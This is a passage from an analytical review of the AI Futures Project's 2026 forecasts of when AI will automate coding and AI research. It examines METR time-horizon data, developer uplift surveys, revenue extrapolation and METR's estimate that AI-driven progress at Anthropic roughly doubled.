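Neither model had changed, and about two thirds of the difference in growth comes from GPT-4's lower score. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends. It considered the new set better overall, and the longer tasks measure recent models more precisely. But people had been timed completing only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

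### The results for new models

In February METR added results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The authors judged that these models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Both estimates are longer than METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and close to its 131 days since 2023.

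Opus 4.6 had the most striking result, a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of public tasks about optimising AI code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR had also just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter.

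A more awkward problem for the forecast is that the AI Futures Model bases its requirement for AC on the 80% horizon, which was only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a LessWrong post about the new data, noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to a slower trend after o3, and that Opus 4.6 was roughly on that trend.

The way METR fits its curves may explain part of this. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

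METR also tried giving every model's curve the same steepness, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other methods it compared. A commenter on the April update put the doubling time of 80% horizons at 125 days under that method. That is almost exactly the four months Kokotajlo estimated, so his estimate was reasonable for the 80% horizon too.

It was less clear whether the pace would last. *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reason as Kokotajlo had in December. He had also written then that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends continued, and so far they had. But three months is a short time to test his prediction of a slowdown within a year or two. Even a temporary speedup justifies somewhat earlier dates, because the progress isn't lost when it ends.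 If horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they end up about ten times as long, a gain that would otherwise have taken two more years.

### What the two changes are worth

Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC needs from three years of work to one. A threefold cut removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which saves about six months at four months each. A shorter doubling time saves time on every doubling that remains. Starting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026, and counting a year of work as 2,000 hours, a steady exponential trend gives these dates:

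| Horizon required for AC | Doublings left | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.3 | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| 1 year | 10.7 | January 2031 | September 2029 |

The faster doubling accounts for about a year and a half of the difference between October 2031 and September 2029, and the lower requirement accounts for the remaining six months.

Kokotajlo's median moved by less than these two years. His model already assumed that later doublings would take less time, partly because AI speeds up research, so there were fewer months to cut from his forecast. These assumptions also explain why his date was mid-2028, more than a year before the earliest date in the table. Someone who accepts METR's data but rejects the assumptions would expect AC later than he did.

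In this calculation, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in Opus 4.6's measured horizon. If the true horizon were 40% shorter than measured, AC would need about 0.7 more doublings and arrive three months later. A one-month error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it would move the date by almost a year.

### The horizon an AC needs

The new doubling times are based on data, and more measurements can correct them. The authors gave only one reason for the lower requirement, "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which is one forecaster's impression of a single model. They reported no similar cut by Lifland.

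The cut makes sense if Opus 4.6 was more useful at real work than its measured horizon suggested, because an AI might then replace programmers at a shorter horizon than Kokotajlo had thought. But if the model impressed him only because it was more capable than he expected, its score on METR's test already reflected that, and also lowering the requirement counted the same evidence twice. The update doesn't make clear which he meant.

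Six months is small compared with the uncertainty about what time horizon an AC requires. In December, Kokotajlo asked whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. Those values are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years at his new rate. Lifland's December requirement of 125 years was seven doublings above Kokotajlo's new one. This difference probably explains much of the two-year gap between their AC medians.

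METR's data can't settle the matter. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and one year of work is 125 times that. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares AI with skilled people who are new to the project. A programmer who has spent years on a company's code would finish many comparable tasks sooner. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC, and it no longer used time horizons as its main anchor.

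### Revenue and opinion inside the companies

The authors also cited evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release and about five times the September figure. Anthropic's total revenue had passed $10 billion and was still growing about tenfold a year. Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers were paying for work they wanted done. But using it to predict when AC will arrive also requires a rough estimate of how much an AC would earn.

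It was also unclear how long such growth could continue. When a reader asked about revenue at the end of 2026, one of the authors replied that the trend implied $100 billion a year for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI. The author found such a large lead hard to imagine, since Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI and would have to divert some of it from research or earn much more from each chip.

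Some researchers at AI companies, whom the authors respected, still expected automated AI research even sooner than the authors did. The authors gave this a little weight. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people did expect it had to count slightly in favour. They acknowledged that many other researchers had later dates. The optimists had said much the same before, so their views are a better reason for having an early date than for changing it. The authors also cited the 65% pace from their grading of the scenario.

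### How other forecasters changed their dates

Other forecasters had been surprised too. Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, described her mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Early in 2026 she had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but in February Opus 4.6's time horizon was already only one doubling short of that.

FutureSearch brought its date for a superhuman coder forward one year, from 2032 to 2031. It was struck by how closely some events resembled AI 2027. In the scenario, for example, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and attributed this to general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government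 to slow AI development, but was less sure by how much.

Greenblatt said the AI Futures Project's new numbers seemed reasonable. He at first placed himself between the two forecasters, but after looking more closely at his estimates, he decided he was close to Lifland, with a somewhat earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. His median for full automation of AI research was about early 2031, and he gave it a 25% chance of happening by mid-2028.

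Greenblatt explained his change of mind in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from 15% to a little under 30%. A reader asked why he had moved so far when the measured trend seemed to justify a smaller change. He replied that he now expected faster progress in general, more acceleration from AI itself and an earlier start to superexponential growth.

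Much of his evidence came from trying the models on very large projects. He gave them two pieces of software to write that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. After an hour or two of guidance from him at the start, the AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. It did well because it could write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever failed, so it could usually recover from a bad decision. He estimated that 50% time horizons on easily checked tasks that needed no new ideas were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, compared with the four times he had expected.

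Greenblatt also found evidence for later dates. The models were poor at judging which ideas to pursue and whether their own work was good, and their judgement was improving much more slowly than their coding. On a hard AI research task, his system made somewhere between a few days and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by tweaking what already existed. Slow improvement in judgement probably helps explain why he put TED-AI about a year later than Lifland did, even though he expected AC sooner. He warned that his estimates were unstable and had shifted within the previous week.

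His results make the requirement for AC harder to interpret. By his estimates, the same models had a horizon of at least a month on easily checked software, about half a day on METR's tasks, and perhaps a third to a half of that on typical work inside an AI company. A one-year requirement is therefore unclear unless the forecaster specifies the kind of task, and the relevant tasks for AC are the company's own work.

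A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought that the long horizons depended partly on how a horizon is defined. A large team might finish the same projects with each person working for only a few days and knowing little about the whole, since anyone can pick a failing test and fix it. The AI's horizon might therefore be days, not months, if it is measured by how long each person has to stay on the project. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but added that an AI with a horizon of only a week on that measure could still speed up AI research a lot, because a company could run so many copies of it.

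## Forecasts from coding speedup and revenue in August 2026

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by about half a year and stopped using time horizon alone to set the requirement for an Automated Coder (AC). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the method changed because it was unclear what time horizon an AC needs, and because people disagreed so strongly about superexponential growth that the same data could support very different dates. In December, the assumption about superexponential growth alone had moved Kokotajlo's result by five years.

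The August 2026 forecasts added two other methods, one that extrapolates coding uplift at AI companies and one that extrapolates revenue. Kokotajlo had already said in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift if the data existed. By August some data existed, mostly from asking people how much AI helped them.

### Extrapolating uplift

A programmer without AI works at 1x, so an uplift of 1.25x means that AI contributes an extra 0.25. The simple version of the method assumes that this extra part, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially until it reaches the level that corresponds to AC. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x now, 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months:

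(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19

log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift at AC | 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
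| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |

The method's main advantage is that its forecast depends little on the uplift required for AC. Raising that requirement from 10x to 32x adds less than two doublings, whereas the time horizons that Kokotajlo had considered for AC in December were about ten doublings apart. The doubling time matters more, because each month added to it delays AC by more than four months.

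In the full AI Futures Model, the forecaster enters today's uplift, its doubling time, and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, rather than the 20x. The model then calculates how capable an AI must be to do all of those tasks. Uplift at that point is typically about 32x. The authors used a lower figure in the simple version because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. In the full model, the doubling time also gets shorter as AC approaches, and AI speeds up the research that improves AI. With Kokotajlo's estimates, the full model gave a date of about December 2027 after combining all three methods.

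### A trial that developers didn't want to join

Kokotajlo took his lower bound for current uplift from METR's attempt to repeat its 2025 trial. METR (2026) began the new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. It again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
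|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considered the data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others used several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

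A trial can greatly understate uplift if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, which AI shortens to 1.9 hours each, and one 20-hour task, which AI shortens to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, an uplift of 2x. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the total falls only from 18 hours to 17.1, and the measured uplift is 1.05x.

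A blogger's reanalysis suggests a smaller effect than this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the most accelerated developer. But the reanalysis can cover only the tasks that developers submitted, so it provides little evidence about tasks they found too painful to attempt without AI.

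Kokotajlo was right that the study probably understated the benefit, and he treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The true speedup could be lower, though, since chance alone could have produced a 4% speedup. The study also measured open-source developers using late-2025 tools, while his forecast is about AI companies' engineers using the much better models of August 2026.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

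The evidence for the doubling time came from two Anthropic surveys. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, reports that seven members of Anthropic's technical staff each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Six estimated how much more productive it made them: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or an uplift of 1.25x. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports a second survey with a geometric mean uplift of about 4x compared with no AI.

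The extra part had therefore grown twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If that pace continued, it would bring AC forward to the spring of 2027.

The two surveys are hard to compare. The first asked a handful of people chosen from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second polled 130 people on Slack. One figure is a median and the other a geometric mean, but this matters less than it might seem. Starting from the geometric mean of the six answers from September, 1.35x, gives a doubling time of 2.3 months.

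The authors made a larger correction for Mythos Preview, which was well above the trend of earlier Claude models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated when a model that good would have arrived on the old trend and used that date instead of the actual one, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. This treated seven months of growth as if it had taken a little over a year. The correction makes sense if Mythos was a one-off jump, but it is too cautious if the trend had become steeper. Anthropic did not know which was true.

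Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. Moving from 3.5 months to five delays AC by about half a year, which is about as much as the entire August revision changed the date.

### When a biased survey is still useful

Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much their own product helps them. The authors argued that this doesn't distort the growth rate unless the bias has increased significantly over time. That holds if employees exaggerate AI's extra contribution by the same factor each time. For example, if they exaggerate it threefold, the reported speedups of 1.25x and 4x correspond to true speedups of 1.08x and 2x, and the extra contribution has still grown twelvefold. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for current uplift is consistent with this example, and 1.08x falls within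 the range that METR found in late 2025.

The calculation fails if the bias grew between September and April. For example, if the staff were right in September but exaggerated threefold in April, AI's contribution grew only fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. After the correction for Mythos, the doubling time would be a little over six months, and AC would arrive in late 2028.

The bias is likely to grow, because as AI improves, people use it for work they would never have bothered to do by hand, and report how long that work would have taken them. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else that week, the researcher's average speedup is 3.9x, however little the website is worth. Respondents reported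 a median speedup of 3x, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question.

METR also asked how this value had changed over time. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and an expected 2.5x for March 2027. In the simple model, the change over the past year gives a doubling time of about seven months and an AC in early 2029. The expected change over the next year gives a doubling time of more than 20 months and an AC in late 2033. Neither doubling time should replace Kokotajlo's, because the question covered all of people's work, more than a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. People are also bad at predicting exponential growth. Still, the doubling time is the model's most influential input, and estimates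 of it depend heavily on who is asked and what the question covers.

### Other estimates of the current level

Kokotajlo also drew on a private estimate by Greenblatt, who thought AI made AI research staff as a whole about 1.7x as productive. The figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Greenblatt's public estimates from April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, were a little lower, at about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. He also objected there that Anthropic hadn't explained what its 4x meant. It could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the speed, which is a far stronger claim.

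Greenblatt thought the stronger claim very unlikely. He said that believing it would cut his median forecast for AC from four years away to about 1.3. A properly run survey inside one company could therefore move his forecast by more than two and a half years. Anthropic didn't treat its own number as a measure of overall progress. It noted that testing promising ideas takes computing power as well as labour, and estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than 2x.

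One estimate relies on output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies for a researcher who used to spend half of the time coding and gets no help with the other half:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x

The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, because people shift their time towards the most valuable work, and the amount of code reflects that shift. Kwa allowed for AI being less helpful with the most important code and chose 2.5x as a central estimate. On the same assumptions, that corresponds to a coding uplift of about 6x (2.5²), which would make Kokotajlo's 2x much too low and bring AC forward to the spring of 2027.

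But lines of code are a poor measure of work. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a similar amount, Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift falls to about 2x and his estimate of coding uplift to about 4x. Some of the code may also be barely useful. For instance, Kwa's colleagues used AI to build a visual map of how a project's tasks depended on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

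Kokotajlo's 2x is a sensible compromise between 1.04x and 6x, but a single figure doesn't show how large the uncertainty is. With his other inputs unchanged, 1.04x gives a forecast of AC in spring 2030, and 6x gives spring 2027.

### Revenue and the weighting of the three methods

The revenue method uses the past relationship between revenue and capability, in which the leading AI developer's annualised revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster extends that curve and guesses how much the company will be earning when it first has an AC. The model converts that revenue into an ECI score and calculates when AI will reach it.

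Using ECI rather than the calendar lets the forecast respond to events. If data centre construction slows, ECI rises more slowly and so does revenue. The authors put current ECI growth at 15 points a year, so the historical relationship between ECI and revenue implies tenfold revenue growth each year. They thought this would slow soon and used five- to sevenfold as their median for the current rate. If an AC required a hundred times today's revenue, it would be two years away at tenfold annual growth and about two years and seven months away at sixfold.

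Revenue also depends on things that have little to do with capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the method accounts for these only through the forecasters' choice of inputs. There is also no obvious figure for what a company with an AC would earn.

The authors gave uplift the most weight because its required level for AC is clearest and its trend seems closer to a plain exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure, and revenue is less directly about coding than either. The model forecasts separately with each method, then mixes the three distributions by weight, so the final forecast keeps the early and late dates each method allows.

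### The new medians

Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, published his own forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster | AC median, April | AC median, August | 10% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 | October 2070 |

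The authors described their timelines as only slightly shorter. That is fair in absolute terms, but Kokotajlo's median went from a little over two years away in April to 15 months away in August.

Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the probability of AC arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He suspected that AI's unreliable judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and start to limit how much AI could speed up work.

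Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away, or no later than about February 2029, compared with mid-2029 in April. One reader was struck that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were not getting closer together. Lifland agreed that the gap had stayed about the same and found this somewhat concerning. The gap was about four years in April, which implies that Lifland's median was now around the start of 2033.

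The medians for superintelligence (ASI) must be later still. How much later depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland wrote that the model took one year to get from AC to ASI with Kokotajlo's parameters, and 1.75 years if he changed only the research taste parameter to his own value. Takeoffs of that length suggest ASI in about 2029 for Kokotajlo and in 2033 at the earliest for Lifland.

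In August, the model began to account for the time it takes to train a new AI before a better algorithm can be used, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, which favors a faster takeoff; Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. Lifland's change came after preliminary results from an unpublished test by P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

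A reader of the update noticed that Kokotajlo's numbers, quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, had moved in different directions. His medians had moved earlier, but his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. These changes are consistent because he had become more confident, which narrows a distribution at both ends, and because slower takeoffs make it less likely that TED-AI follows AC within a few months.

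### Whether three matching answers are better than one

Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date for AC. He wrote that he had guessed the parameters without first working out what they would imply. He also noted that progress, which the authors now estimated at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, pointed to a similar date.

The agreement is some evidence for these dates, because METR's test tasks, staff surveys and company accounts are different kinds of data and could have produced dates many years apart. It also shows that his forecast no longer depends on the disputed shape of the time-horizon trend.

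But all three methods share a model, with the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research, so a mistake there would move all three dates together. Each method also needs at least one number that no data can supply, and Kokotajlo chose them all. He already believed that AC would arrive around mid-2028, which could have influenced his choices. He knew without calculating that a shorter doubling time means an earlier date, and his plausible range for that input alone covers more than a year.

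The authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his. The three forecasters used the same methods and had access to much the same evidence, yet their final medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, which suggests that who makes the forecast affects the result more than which method they use.

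Nor is the scenario's pace a fourth independent check. Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, and its grades already include time horizons, uplift and revenue.

A better test would have a different person apply each method and choose its inputs without knowing the others' results. Kokotajlo claimed only "some reason to be somewhat more confident", and the agreement supports roughly that small an increase in confidence.

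### Forecasting the fastest feasible path

The update also changed what the dates mean. From August on, all the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. The authors admitted that they had never been clear about this. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for such delays, but they hadn't thought much about them, and some authors had explicitly assumed that there would be none.

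The April 2025 forecast had used a similar condition, assuming that there would be no deliberate slowdown. The authors returned to this kind of condition because they thought a forecast of what is technically possible was more informative than one that also depended on guesses about politics.

The two kinds of forecast can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nothing slows it down, and gives a slowdown that would rule out that date a 20% chance. The overall chance that AC arrives by then is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the median for the actual date is later than 2027. Anyone using the August dates to plan for actual events therefore has to add an allowance for delays, which the authors did not supply. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. If a government restricts AI in 2027 and AC hasn't arrived by 2030, someone will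 have to judge whether it would have arrived without the restrictions.

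## The forecast returns to 2027 in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after the August update, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was now causing most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

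The update's title ends "in 2027 After All", a reference to the scenario, in which a SAR arrives in August 2027. But the authors' own medians had never been that early since publication. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder (SC), an easier milestone, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. The November forecast therefore more than undid the delays of 2025, since it was earlier than the authors' forecasts at publication.

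### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

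The public part of the argument relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably progressing at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

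With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models rule this out and raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9x. The size of the remaining acceleration is still open to dispute, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thought a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. The trend steepens on either reading, which suggests that the authors' August correction for Mythos was too cautious, because it assumed an unchanged trend.

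METR also guessed that AI was causing "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter. The redactions include the grounds for the 80% guess,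 which the November forecasts rely on heavily.

Anthropic's statements make the headline figure more credible. In August it publicly acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

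In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From twice as fast to 1.7x

METR's figure covers all causes. To find the part that AI is responsible for, a forecaster has to remove the rest. Applying the 80% share to the extra speed gives:

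1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

So without AI's help, progress would still be somewhat faster than its historical rate, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast again. Treating the factors as multiplicative gives almost the same answer, since 2^0.8 is also about 1.7. The result depends much more on METR's estimate of the total than on this choice.

| Estimate of the total | Pace relative to the earlier rate | AI-driven pace if AI causes 80% of the extra speed |
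|---|---|---|
| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| All developers included | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8x | 2.4x |

An AI-driven speedup of 1.3x would have surprised few forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, for example, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Much of the November revision therefore depends on the measured speedup being close to METR's main estimate rather than to the one that includes other companies' models.

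### Why this is more than making staff 1.7x as productive

In August, Greenblatt had privately estimated that AI made AI research staff about 1.7x as productive. The November number looks the same but implies far more help from AI. Cotra (2026) gives the fullest public explanation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, written the day after METR's assessment appeared. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted text.

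Her argument works backwards from the speed of progress to the speed of the researchers:

1. AI researchers mainly improve the software, which is only one part of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Better software requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally, so that four times as much labour with the same chips yields only twice as much progress. The increase in labour must then be the square of the increase in software progress. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause, she squares a range of 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4x to 9x.
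3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be around 10x.

The same steps show how different the two 1.7x figures are. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 implies that software accounts for half to two thirds of overall progress.

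| Starting point | Uplift to labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are 1.7x as productive | 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.15x to 1.2x |
| Overall progress is 1.7x as fast | 4x to 6x | 2.1x to 2.4x | 1.7x |

These figures leave out the last step, which would raise the 4x to 6x range further. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to putting every researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many staff would not have the same effect, because people in a large team get in one another's way and have to wait for one another's results.

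The estimate depends heavily on the squaring, which assumes that labour counts for half of research output. If labour counted for two thirds, software progress of 2.5x to 3x would need an uplift of only 4x to 5x. If it counted for one third, the uplift would have to be 16x to 27x, which is hard to believe. Cotra noted that her 10x was close to the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic staff had informally reported from internal models. Those reports give her estimate some support, but employees' reports of their own uplift had been unreliable before, and the assumptions are uncertain enough to allow many other estimates.

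Cotra also applied the estimate to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take more precautions. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when the pace of progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to automated research rather than more computing power. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

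She called METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her third step also gives a reason for caution, because a doubled pace doesn't sustain itself. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

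### Five months ahead of the scenario

Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7x AI-driven pace was five months ahead of AI 2027, which means the scenario doesn't reach that pace until about April 2027. The scenario has a research uplift of 1.9x by the end of 2026, but that figure covers only research on algorithms, while the 1.7x covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips. By Cotra's conversion, an overall pace of 1.7x requires algorithms to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which the scenario reaches early in 2027. This rough check gives a lead of less than five months. The exact lead depends on how much of total progress comes from software, so it is safer to say that Anthropic was a few months ahead.

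This reversed the grades for uplift, which had been the scenario's worst category in February and was still far below the others in August. But the comparison covers only one company and one measure, so it isn't a new grade for the whole scenario.

The authors had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the model-based ones, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. When he published it, he said he was somewhat more confident than before.

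### The forecasting methods

In August the main question was when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. The November update focuses on SAR, a harder milestone. Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
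| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each point of capability adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
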